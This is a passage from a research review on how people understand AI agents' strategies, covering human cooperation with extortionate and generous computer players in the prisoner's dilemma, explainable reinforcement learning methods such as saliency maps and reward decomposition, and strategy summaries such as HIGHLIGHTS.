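But group play does not explain every such result. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI. Mutzner and colleagues report that the study found no significant difference in cooperation between the two. The partners also had gender labels, which may have made the AI partners seem more human.

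### Extortion by a known computer

Knowing that an opponent is a computer can sometimes make people more cooperative. The evidence concerns "zero-determinant" strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered. A player using one can fix a straight-line relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. Extortionate versions take the larger share of any gain over mutual defection, while generous versions accept the larger share of any loss compared with mutual cooperation.

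Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested one extortionate strategy and one generous strategy with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent's chance of cooperating depended on the previous round.

| Previous round | Extortionate agent cooperates | Generous agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69% | 100% |
| Agent cooperated, person defected | 0% | 18% |
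| Agent defected, person cooperated | 54% | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36% |

Suppose a person always cooperates with the extortionate agent, and let x be the long-run share of rounds in which the agent cooperates. Then x = 0.692x + 0.538(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.64. The person earns 3x, or about 1.9 points a round, and the agent earns 3x + 5(1 − x), or about 3.7. If the person always defects, the agent soon does too, and both earn 1. For each point the person earns above 1, the agent earns three points above 1.

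With the generous agent, steady cooperation brings both players 3 points, while steady defection brings the person about 2.2 and the agent about 0.7. Cooperating is therefore the best reply to both agents, beating steady defection by about 0.9 points with the extortionate agent and 0.8 with the generous one. But people who cooperate with the extortionate agent earn only about half as much as it does.

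In an earlier experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, people did not know they were playing a computer. They cooperated half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, so the generous strategies earned the agent more. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 256 students, 32 in each of eight groups, and varied both the length of the game and whether people knew their opponent was a computer.

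| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People did not know | Generous agent earned more | Generous agent earned more |
| People knew | No significant difference | Extortionate agent earned more |

In the long games where people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate agent averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. People cooperated about equally often with both, in 68 and 65 per cent of rounds respectively. Their cooperation with the extortionate agent rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred. The fixed relationship between the scores implies that people scored about 1.6 points a round against the extortionate agent and 2.8 against the generous one.

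Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. Consistent with this, people who knew they were facing a computer were more willing to cooperate after it had defected. Someone who thinks an unfair opponent is human may give up points to punish it. Punishing a computer may seem pointless, so people may instead look for the reply that earns them the most. Telling people that their opponent is a machine reduced cooperation with S++, but it may also make them less likely to retaliate against an extortionate agent.

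People knew that their opponent was a computer but not how it chose its moves, so they still needed time to find the best reply. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would learn faster if they knew that the strategy was fixed. Disclosing the probabilities as well would let people calculate the best reply before the first round. It would also make the unfairness obvious, and some people might refuse to cooperate out of principle.

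### Announcing a superhuman opponent in StarCraft II

People who are told how strong an agent is in a competitive game already know that it is playing to win, but they still have to guess whether they can beat it. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) studied this in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Some players learned that their opponent had superhuman abilities, such as carrying out far more actions per minute than a person can, but not which units it would build or when it would attack.

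The study included 32 human players. The table compares the average ratings, out of 5, from those who faced the superhuman agent with and without the disclosure. Trust here meant willingness to play the agent again or learn from its play.

| Player's skill | Fairness: not told | Fairness: told | Trust: not told | Trust: told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3.50 | 2.20 | 3.50 | 4.80 |
| Intermediate | 4.25 | 2.67 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
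| Expert | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 4.60 |

Novice, intermediate and expert players all rated the agent as less fair when they knew it was superhuman. Novices and experts trusted it more, while intermediate players trusted it less. People may well admire an opponent's skill and want to learn from it while feeling the match was unfair.

However, the sample is far too small to show that the effect depends on expertise. The 32 players were divided among three skill levels and three versions of the opponent, so each group had fewer than four people on average. The published averages are consistent with groups of two to five. The trust score of 3.00 among intermediate players is probably the average of three ratings, and raising one of them by two points would remove most of the apparent drop. Chua and colleagues report no significance tests for the human ratings. The lower fairness ratings at all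 three skill levels are worth testing in a larger study, but little more can be concluded from them.

The paper's large, statistically significant effects come from simulated players. Chua and colleagues had a language model, Gemini, answer as invented novices and experts. Disclosure raised the simulated novices' fairness ratings from 1.85 to 3.65 and the simulated experts' from 1.55 to 3.45. The human ratings moved in the opposite direction, so the simulation can't make up for the small number of human participants.

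Chua and colleagues report that experts who had been trying new ways to beat the agent decided it was unbeatable once they knew its abilities, and turned to lesser goals such as surviving as long as possible. This is plausible, and would matter because disclosing an agent's strength could stop people from finding its weaknesses. But the paper does not report how many human players changed their tactics, and much of its discussion of behaviour concerns the simulated players.

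### Would disclosing the strategy remove the machine penalty?

The effect of revealing a machine's strategy probably depends on why people cooperate less with machines. If they expect a machine to defect, learning that it plays tit-for-tat should reassure them. If they feel free to exploit a machine they expect to cooperate, learning that it always cooperates could make them cooperate even less, because they could exploit it without risk. Revealing a conditional rule such as tit-for-tat should help in both cases, as long as the game is likely to continue, because the rule offers cooperation and punishes defection.

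There is some evidence for both causes. In the experiments by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues and by Karpus and colleagues, people defected against machines that they expected to cooperate. But distrust is the more likely reason that selectors avoided labelled agents in the early rounds, because they could not gain by turning down a partner they believed to be generous.

A direct test would have the same program play tit-for-tat with everyone. Half the participants would believe it was a person and half that it was a machine, and half of each group would be told the rule. If disclosure removed the penalty, people who knew the rule would cooperate equally often under both labels. As a step in this direction, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues propose telling people about a bot's ability to learn and its tendency to cooperate. None of the experiments described here varied both the label and whether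 people were told the rule.

Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, in which people chatted with GPT-5.2, comes closest because people knew their partner was an AI, usually saw it state a rule, and showed no sign of a machine penalty. But it did not separate the effect of the rule from that of the AI's promises. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Zhen Wang and colleagues (2024) also report that language-model agents could overcome the penalty when they could communicate. They gave the agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas in an experiment with 1,152 people, and judging by the paper's title, it was the fair agents that overcame the penalty. That experiment varied how the agents behaved, not whether people knew their strategies.

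The experiment by Duffy and colleagues is a purer case of disclosure because people knew the computer's exact rule. They cooperated often in the longest games, which suggests that people don't necessarily cooperate less with a known machine if they also know that it will punish defection. But the figures for human pairs came from other experiments, and nobody in this one believed that the player following grim trigger was human.

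## Explaining single decisions to people watching an agent play

Duffy and colleagues could explain their computer's rule in the instructions because they had chosen it themselves. An agent that has learned to play usually has no short rule that researchers could state, only the numbers in a neural network. Researchers can instead explain the agent's decisions one at a time to people watching it play. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and separates methods that explain a single action from those that explain a stretch of play or the whole policy. Explanations of single actions reveal a strategy only if people can infer it from them.

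### What spectators look for

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017), ten pairs of StarCraft II players watched a 16-minute replay and tried to understand one of the competitors, which they believed was an AI. That competitor was really a human professional, because the researchers could not find a program that played well enough. The pairs could pause, rewind and inspect anything on the map. A companion study, *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017), analysed how professional commentators explained ten tournament games.

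The table shows how many questions of each kind the spectators asked, and how many of the commentators' explanations answered questions of that kind. One explanation could answer several questions.

| Question | Spectators asked (of 202) | Commentators answered (of 1,024) |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening, or what happened? | 148 | 595 |
| What could happen? | 16 | 376 |
| How should one play? | 9 | 233 |
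| How good was that move? | 8 | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 14 | 27 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 7 | 6 |

Earlier research on other kinds of software had found that people mostly want to know why the software did something. Here only about 10 per cent of the spectators' questions were "why" questions, and about half of those came up when something surprised them. Two talkative pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, but the other eight pairs asked "what" and "why" questions in proportions similar to theirs. In a fast game, people have to work out what the agent did before they can wonder why.

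They also missed much of what they were looking for. Eight pairs listed building a new base as a decision critical to the outcome, yet seven of them overlooked at least one of the game's eight new bases. Penney and colleagues traced nine of these lapses to distractions, eight of which were units that were fighting or seemed about to fight. Once the fighting started, the pairs also stopped noting decisions about scouting, although scouting continued and they considered it important. Spectators left to themselves may therefore base their understanding of a strategy on its most dramatic moments.

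The commentators rarely explained why a player had made a move. Dodge and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable audiences may not have needed such explanations, or that there was no time to connect the current move to an earlier event while the game continued. Commentators often gave a general rule instead. One said that a player who sees four enemy units across the map needs more zerglings, which are cheap fighting units, and so can build fewer workers. This rule has the form of a strategy because it links a situation to an action, but it describes good play in general and would mislead spectators about an agent that plays unusually.

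### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced an agent's choice. One way to make such a map is to change something in the game, run the agent's network again and see how much its estimates change. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, did this in a simple game of their own. At each turn, an agent had to attack one of four objects, such as a fort or a town. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends were harmed.

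In an invented example, the agent expects 70 points from attacking a large enemy fort. The software lowers the fort's health by 30 per cent, and the estimate rises to 90. It then restores the health and makes the fort small, and the estimate becomes 73. The fort therefore appears bright on the map for health, where the estimate changed by 20 points, and dim on the map for size, where it changed by 3. Anderson and colleagues made five such maps. The other three covered whether an object was a friend or an enemy, whether it was a city or a fort, and whether a tank was present.

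The researchers told participants that the maps were like "where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to grasp, but it may lead people to read too much into a bright spot. The map shows that the fort's health mattered, but not whether the agent prefers weak forts or strong ones, or what it expects to gain.

### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition splits a Q-value into parts that people can name. If s is the state of the game and a is an action, then

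Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + Q₃(s, a) + …

where each part is the future reward of one type that the agent expects. The agent learns the parts separately, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. Spectators see the parts as a row of bars for each action. The agent built by Anderson and colleagues used six types of reward, but three are enough for an invented example.

| Expected future reward | Attack the weak fort | Attack the strong fort |
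|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemy forts | 30 | 60 |
| Destruction of enemy forts | 90 | 40 |
| Harm to friends | −70 | −30 |
| Total | 50 | 70 |

The agent attacks the strong fort. The totals alone show only that it preferred this fort by 20 points. The bars show that it gave up 50 points of expected destruction for 30 points of extra damage and 40 points of avoided harm to friends. Without the row for harm to friends, the weak fort would have scored higher, by 120 to 100.

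Reward bars can show people things about an agent that its moves don't. During training, the agent built by Anderson and colleagues sometimes attacked at random and hit its friends, so it learned to expect losses from future attacks on them. It still expected these losses after training, when it no longer moved at random and attacked friends only if it had no other choice. All eight participants who noticed this mistaken expectation had seen the reward bars.

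### Describing the agent and predicting it

Anderson and colleagues tested both methods on 124 people at Oregon State University who had not studied computer science or AI. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

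People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005), and Anderson and colleagues conclude that a significant improvement required both. Either kind may still help on its own. When they compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.086).

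The best description came from a participant who had seen everything. They worked out that the agent attacked the largest bases to take damage, because if it survived too long it might have to attack its own allies. That would have been hard to guess from the moves.

Participants' predictions did not improve over the 14 decisions in any group, even though they saw more and more explanations. When the agent attacked one enemy and left another to threaten a friend, 77 per cent predicted wrongly, which is slightly worse than guessing among four objects. At three of the decisions, people with both kinds of explanation did worst and the control group did best. Some of those with both kinds tried to consider everything they had seen, while people in the control group used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both kinds also ran out of time 17 times, compared with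 10 times in the other three groups together.

The decisions varied so much in difficulty that a modest improvement in people's predictions could have gone unnoticed. Even so, people can evidently describe an agent's goals better without being noticeably better at predicting its actions.

### Causal explanations

Reward bars show what an agent expects to gain, but not how a move should produce that gain. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a graph of causes and effects for a simplified version of StarCraft II. An agent builds supply depots and barracks, which allow it to train soldiers, which allow it to destroy enemy units and buildings. The researchers drew the graph by hand, and the software then learned from the agent's games how strongly each action affects the next quantity in the chain.

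If a spectator asks why the agent built a supply depot, the software follows the chain of effects from that action to the agent's goal. It answers that more depots allow more soldiers, and that the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. For longer chains, it includes only the first and last links to keep the answer short.

Answering a "why not" question requires a comparison. Suppose the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers. It builds another depot, and the spectator asks why it did not build barracks.

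1. The software finds the chain for the action the agent took, from depots through soldiers to destroyed enemies.
2. It finds the chain for the other action, from barracks through soldiers to destroyed enemies.
3. It estimates the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. These are the same as the present ones except that the agent would have 3 depots.
4. It reports the difference. The agent wanted more depots, with the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

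The third step contains the rule that the agent would build barracks if it had three depots. This rule is part of the agent's strategy, but the sentence given to the spectator leaves out the number of depots.

Madumal and colleagues tested the method on 120 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, 30 in each of four conditions. Participants watched five clips of the agent, and all but the group without explanations could ask "why" and "why not" questions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned nothing.

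| Explanation | Mean prediction score (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Which quantities an action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little. People given causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the simpler explanations (p = 0.034). They predicted about 5.5 of the eight clips correctly, compared with 4.2 for those without. The more detailed version was not significantly better than either alternative.

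Madumal and colleagues had also expected that people who understood the agent better would trust it more. They found no significant differences in how confident people were in the agent or how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. One reason they offer is that the agent may not have been a trustworthy StarCraft player. If so, a rise in trust would have been a mistake. People who got causal explanations made better predictions but did not rate their own understanding significantly higher.

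### Wrong ideas that persist

Spectators come to an agent with preconceptions. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes work in an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The researchers recruited people with 50 to 100 hours of experience in StarCraft II to defend a base, and gave them an AI helper that they could switch on or off. They had deliberately made the helper fail in certain situations. For example, when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and there was an odd number of marines, the helper stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy.

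Participants formed what Druce and colleagues call "impressively wrong" mental models, and many held on to them. Several people decided after a few failures that the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way. Many attributed feelings and plans to the helper. For example, they said it was "scared of the big enemies", or saw elaborate tactics in an agent that only attacked whatever was nearest. These players knew commercial games, whose designers try to make computer characters behave as people expect.

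Explanations did eventually help. Participants learned when to use the helper, and some moved their own units to draw enemies out of the quarter of the map where the helper would fail. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. But an experimenter guided participants through the display, showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play, and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. The result shows that people can correct a wrong mental model with a good deal of help, but brief explanations during a game may not be enough.

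### What newer studies have changed

More recent studies use harder tests of what people have learned. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people an explanation of an agent's decision and asked which of the four goals it was pursuing, so random guesses would be right 25 per cent of the time.

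| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Statement of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People identified the agent's goal more accurately with the two forward-looking explanations than with the two about the next action. But with expected rewards, this was mostly because they recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life by its negative rewards. They did little better than chance on the other three goals. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal, so the maps seem to have misled people. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

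Causal methods now depend less on the researcher's knowledge of the game. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue that the graph used by Madumal and colleagues links causes directly to actions, which in a game with many units often restates the rules, such as that attacking units attack bases. Their own software learns a graph from recorded games, though experts still choose the quantities in it. For each pair of quantities, the software estimates how a change in one affects the other while everything else is held fixed, and draws an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates have the same sign.

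In one example from MicroRTS, a small strategy game, the graph showed that barracks lead to more archer-like units, which lead to fewer heavy enemy units. Eight experienced players each predicted what would happen next, once with such a graph and once without. All eight were right with the graph, and four were right without it. The researchers treat this as exploratory, and so few answers can't support much more.

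Language models can now write the explanations, which is the largest practical change. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The software first trains a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the agent. It then gives a language model the questions and answers that led to the current move, and the model turns them into ordinary prose.

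Without this grounding, the language model made up plausible reasons. The researchers tested situations in which the engineer's next move could fit either clearing rubble on sight or exploring every room first. GPT-4 tended to describe the agent as clearing rubble on sight, presumably because that seemed sensible. When the agent was exploring first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90 per cent of cases when given the path through the tree, and in none when given only examples of the agent's moves. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may reason better from examples, but any model that favours sensible explanations could make the same kind of mistake about an agent that behaves oddly.

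The 29 people in the study predicted the agent's next move best with the grounded explanations. Their odds of being right were about 4 times as high as with no explanation and 14 times as high as with the ungrounded ones. A fluent but ungrounded explanation may therefore have been worse than none, although the researchers did not test that comparison. Yet people did not significantly prefer the grounded explanations to the ungrounded ones, and could not reliably tell which statements the model had made up.

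### Whether single moves add up to a strategy

An explanation of one move may fit several strategies, just as "I defected because you defected" fits both tit-for-tat and grim trigger. In the search-and-rescue game, an engineer that explores first and one that clears rubble on sight might both walk east to the same room. The explanation "It is going to look in the next room" would be true of both. Telling people that the engineer checked only for unexplored rooms and ignored the rubble it could see would help them much more.

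A correct explanation of one move may not help people predict the next. When the rubble-clearing agent was about to complete a task, GPT-4's grounded explanations were right about the agent's strategy and goal in every case that Zhang, Guo and colleagues checked. But when GPT-4 predicted the following move from those explanations, it was right only 40 per cent of the time. The path through the tree covered the current task and contained little about what came after it.

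In one of the two founding experiments, causal explanations helped people predict the agent's later moves, while in the other, reward bars and saliency maps had no visible effect on predictions. One difference is that every causal explanation showed part of the same small graph, so people could add each explanation to what they had already learned. Participants did only slightly worse on the four of eight test clips that required them to combine chains from different explanations. But each set of reward bars gave new numbers for a new situation, and people had to find the pattern themselves. The causal explanations also described a StarCraft agent with only four actions, which made its strategy easier to learn.

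Explanations should therefore be more useful when they state a condition that applies beyond the current move. Participants in Druce and colleagues' study could plan around the helper's failures because they learned when it would fail. Saulières notes that this field still has relatively few methods for finding what would have to change for an agent to act differently.

It may also help to say what a move prepares for. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which extends the causal method, reports that when 30 people explained a StarCraft agent's behaviour in their own words, they mostly mentioned a future action. Its software can explain that the agent is training a marine because it has fewer than 18 soldiers and needs more to attack. In a test with 90 people, the extended explanations produced better outcomes than the original causal ones or no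 explanation.

The Ms. Pacman study does not settle the question, because people based each answer on an explanation of one situation. Twenty saliency maps might reveal a goal that a single map does not. But they would take far longer to study, and people would have to choose which moves to look at. Choosing those moves for them is a different method of disclosure, which researchers have also combined with reward bars.

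### Whether a convincing explanation is true of the agent

People are easily satisfied with explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics with a program that recommended moves. Some participants read useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", while others read empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous". They argue that almost any explanation raises satisfaction, whatever its quality. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports the same problem in a task about when to claim a pension. People rated empty and useful explanations as equally satisfying, but only the useful ones improved their understanding.

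A satisfying explanation may also be false, and the methods differ in how closely they are tied to the agent. Reward bars show the numbers that the agent adds up to choose its move, but not why the network produced them. Saliency maps made by changing the game also measure the agent's own network, but people may misread them. The graph drawn by Madumal and colleagues describes how StarCraft works, so it would yield the same reason for building a depot even if that reason played no part in the agent's choice. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller say that their learned graphs model the agent's behaviour but do not recover its internal reasoning. A language model's explanation can add its own errors to those of the decision tree it describes.

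Researchers can check whether the model behind an explanation predicts what the agent does. The equations learned by Madumal and colleagues predicted the StarCraft agent's next action about 95 per cent of the time, but only 57 per cent of the time for a simulated two-legged robot. Such a check usually covers situations the agent reaches in normal play, where the agent may look more thoughtful than it is.

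Druce and colleagues studied an agent that played Amidar, an old arcade game about filling in a board while avoiding enemies. The agent dodged down side paths at the last moment, and the researchers wanted to explain such moves with statements like "it turned west to avoid the enemy". To test whether these explanations were true, they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already filled in, or moved the player. The agent's score collapsed each time, even when the change made the game no harder. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations, which the researchers compare to an actor storming out of a room because the script says so. It had no general habit of avoiding enemies, so the explanations would have described something it hadn't learned.

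Zhang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are not guaranteed to match the agent's real decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, much as people get by with rough ideas of what other people and their pets are thinking. That standard is reasonable for a spectator following an ordinary game, but too low for someone deciding whether to rely on the agent in new situations, which is where the Amidar agent failed.

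## Summarising a strategy with selected examples of play

A strategy summary is a small set of examples, usually video clips, which software selects from an agent's games. People can learn more about a strategy from a few well-chosen examples than from a long record of ordinary play. For instance, the two rounds after a defection can be enough to distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, which play identically as long as both players cooperate.

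Even a simple video game has far more situations than a person could watch, and many of them are dull. People who watch whole games may lose interest before the agent does anything revealing. A summary can show only a few situations, so what people learn about the agent depends heavily on which ones it includes.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced the method that later studies usually take as their benchmark. They compare a summary to the videos that sports scouts make of promising players, except that it should include failures as well as successes. Their software looks for the states in which the agent's choice matters most, by the agent's own estimate. The importance of a state s is

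I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

which is the Q-value of the agent's best action minus the Q-value of its worst. A driver choosing between two streets that take equally long is in an unimportant state. A driver about to reach a motorway exit is in an important one, because missing it would cause a long detour.

With the settings that Amir and Amir used, the software works as follows:

1. It lets the agent play 50 games and keeps a running record of the last 40 states.
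2. It calculates the importance of each new state.
3. If one of the summary's five slots is free, the state takes it. If all five are full, the state replaces the least important entry, provided that it is more important.
4. It records ten more states, so that the finished clip shows what led up to the moment and what came of it.
5. After adding an entry, it considers no other state for the next 50 steps, which keeps the clips from overlapping.

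The last rule has a cost, because a dramatic moment that comes soon after a lesser one cannot get a slot of its own.

Suppose a summary of a Pacman agent has only two slots. The agent reaches the four situations below in order, far enough apart for the software to consider each one. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Q-value: left | Q-value: right | Q-value: up | Importance | Slots afterwards |
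|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: empty corridor | 50 | 48 | 47 | 3 | A |
| B: ghost close on the right | 60 | 5 | 40 | 55 | A, B |
| C: power pill on the left | 90 | 55 | 50 | 40 | B, C |
| D: another ghost close on the right | 70 | 5 | 45 | 65 | B, D |

C replaces A, and then D replaces C. The finished summary shows two similar escapes from ghosts and nothing about power pills, which let Pacman eat ghosts for a short time.

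Amir and Amir's second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, makes the clips more varied by comparing each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replacing that state only if the new one is more important. D resembles B and is more important, so it replaces B, and C stays. People then see one escape and one power pill.

Some later studies changed the importance score to the gap between the best and second-best actions, because the original score depends on the worst action, which the agent may never consider. In the Atari version of Ms. Pacman, for example, an agent has nine actions, several of them redundant, and the ones it ignores always have low Q-values. With the new score, the four situations above get 2, 20, 35 and 25, so even the basic version would keep C and D.

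### Choosing the better Pacman player

Amir and Amir trained three Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus each time they picked the better agent.

In the first experiment, 40 people judged the agents from three kinds of summary: highlights, randomly chosen clips, and clips from the beginning of play. With highlights, their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high as with the opening clips and 2.4 times as high as with the random ones. (The paper gives p = 0.001 for the comparison with random clips, but the test statistic implies about 0.008.)

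The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. People struggled to tell the two weaker agents apart using any summary, but they could easily see the gap between the weakest and the strongest even from random clips. Many people who saw the opening clips thought the weakest agent was better than the strongest, apparently because the strongest took more risks early on.

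A second experiment with 48 people compared random clips with both versions of HIGHLIGHTS. The odds of a correct choice were about three times as high with the basic version as with random clips, and five times as high with the more varied one. The varied version did significantly better than the basic one only for the two weakest agents (p = 0.007). Participants explaining those choices often mentioned seeing the weaker agent get eaten, so a single clip may account for much of the improvement.

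Neither people's confidence nor their liking for a summary reliably followed their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with basic highlights than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see only a short summary may think it is enough because they do not know what it left out. In the first experiment, people clearly preferred highlights only for the strongest agent, which had skills that highlights could show, such as luring ghosts towards a power pill and then eating them.

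These experiments tested whether people could judge an agent's skill, but someone can see that an agent rarely gets eaten without being able to predict which way it will turn at the next junction. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Sequeira and Gervasio, makes a similar criticism of the early studies, in which people mostly judged how proficient an agent seemed and whether to trust it. In one of these studies, which used the video game Pong, people saw critical moments from two agents, one of which had trained for much longer. They ended up with an appropriate level of trust in each agent, but this does not show that they knew how either one played.

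### Examples from which people can work out the rest

A summary meant to reveal a strategy should help people predict moves it does not show. One way to build such a summary is to choose examples from which an observer could reconstruct the whole policy. Choosing them requires a model of how the observer reasons. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared two such models.

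In the first model, people predict what the agent will do in a new situation by finding the most similar example and expecting the same action. A good summary for these people has examples varied enough that most new situations resemble one of them. The software builds the summary by repeatedly adding the example that leaves the fewest wrong predictions in other situations.

In the second model, known as inverse reinforcement learning, people work out the agent's goals. They ask what rewards would make its moves sensible, and then how an agent seeking those rewards would act in the new situation. Each example narrows down the possible rewards. Suppose an agent crosses two red tiles when it could have reached the same place by crossing one blue tile. If only the tiles matter, then

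2 × (value of red) ≥ value of blue

The software looks for a few examples whose inequalities together rule out as many possible rewards as the full policy would.

Simulated observers usually reconstructed the agent's policy best from summaries designed for their own way of reasoning. Lage and colleagues then tested 147 people, each on one of two tasks. In one task, the agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles. In the other, it chose between treatments in an HIV simulator, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised. After studying a summary, participants predicted the agent's action in nine situations that the summary had not shown.

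| Task | People with the copying summary | People with the goal summary | Random guessing | Simulated observers with a matching summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment simulator | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% | 67–78% |
| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% | 78–100% |

In the treatment task, 78 per cent of participants described copying when asked how they had made their predictions, and only one described working out goals. The copying summary worked significantly better for them (p < 0.001). On the grid, 27 per cent described working out goals, 15 per cent described copying, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The two summaries worked about equally well in that task.

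Participants who worked out goals on the grid predicted 66 per cent of the moves correctly, against 27 per cent for those who copied. The groups had only 20 and 11 people, and those who described goals may have been more careful, so the difference does not establish that people should think about goals. Which summary participants saw made no difference to their accuracy.

People also noticed patterns that were irrelevant to the agent. Some thought it was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions had said it navigated only by the colour of the tiles. A summary chosen for an ideal observer can therefore fail with real people, who may reason differently from one another and look at the wrong features. Lage and colleagues suggest involving users in the selection. Their study is also the most direct test here of whether a summary reveals a strategy. People got more than half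 of the predictions wrong on average, on both tasks and with either summary.

### Allowing for what the observer already believes

An example teaches people little if they would have expected it anyway. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein address this in a paper for the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They model the observer as someone who considers many possible reward functions and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each example. The observer assumes that the agent usually takes actions with high Q-values but sometimes takes worse ones. An example in which the agent takes action a in state s gets this score:

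score = P(a | s, true rewards) / average of P(a | s, R)

The average is over the reward functions R that the observer still thinks likely. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent probability of turning left at each of two junctions, and the observer expects a left turn with a probability of 90 per cent at the first but only 30 per cent at the second. Showing the first junction scores 0.9/0.9 = 1, and showing the second scores 0.9/0.3 = 3. The software would select the second because showing it corrects a mistaken belief.

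HIGHLIGHTS would give each junction the same score whoever was watching. Some earlier methods took the observer's beliefs into account, but they needed a list of candidate reward functions or policies that included the true one, and the amount of calculation grew with the length of the list. The new method does not use one. In a simulated grid with three goals of different values, the new method brought the observer's beliefs closer to the true rewards than ordinary examples of good play did.

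Choudhury and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people. Its success will depend on whether people reason from goals, which almost nobody did in Lage and colleagues' treatment task. The method also requires knowing each person's initial beliefs. These may be hard to find out, particularly when they are as mistaken as those of Druce and colleagues' StarCraft players.

### Showing two agents in the same situation

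People choosing between two agents usually see a separate summary of each. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) points out that this can make unequal agents look alike. Two competent agents may well agree on which moments are critical and handle them correctly, so their highlights look much the same even if they play very differently elsewhere. If the clips do differ, people still cannot see what one agent would have done in the same situations as the other.

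Their alternative, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for states in which the agents would choose different actions:

1. The first agent plays, and in each state the software checks what the second would have done.
2. When they disagree, the software lets the second agent play on from that state for a few steps, and records where it ends up.
3. It then returns the second agent to the point of disagreement, from which it follows the first agent again until they next disagree.
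4. After several games, the agents swap roles, because the agent in the lead determines which parts of the game they reach.
5. The software ranks the disagreements and keeps the most important ones.

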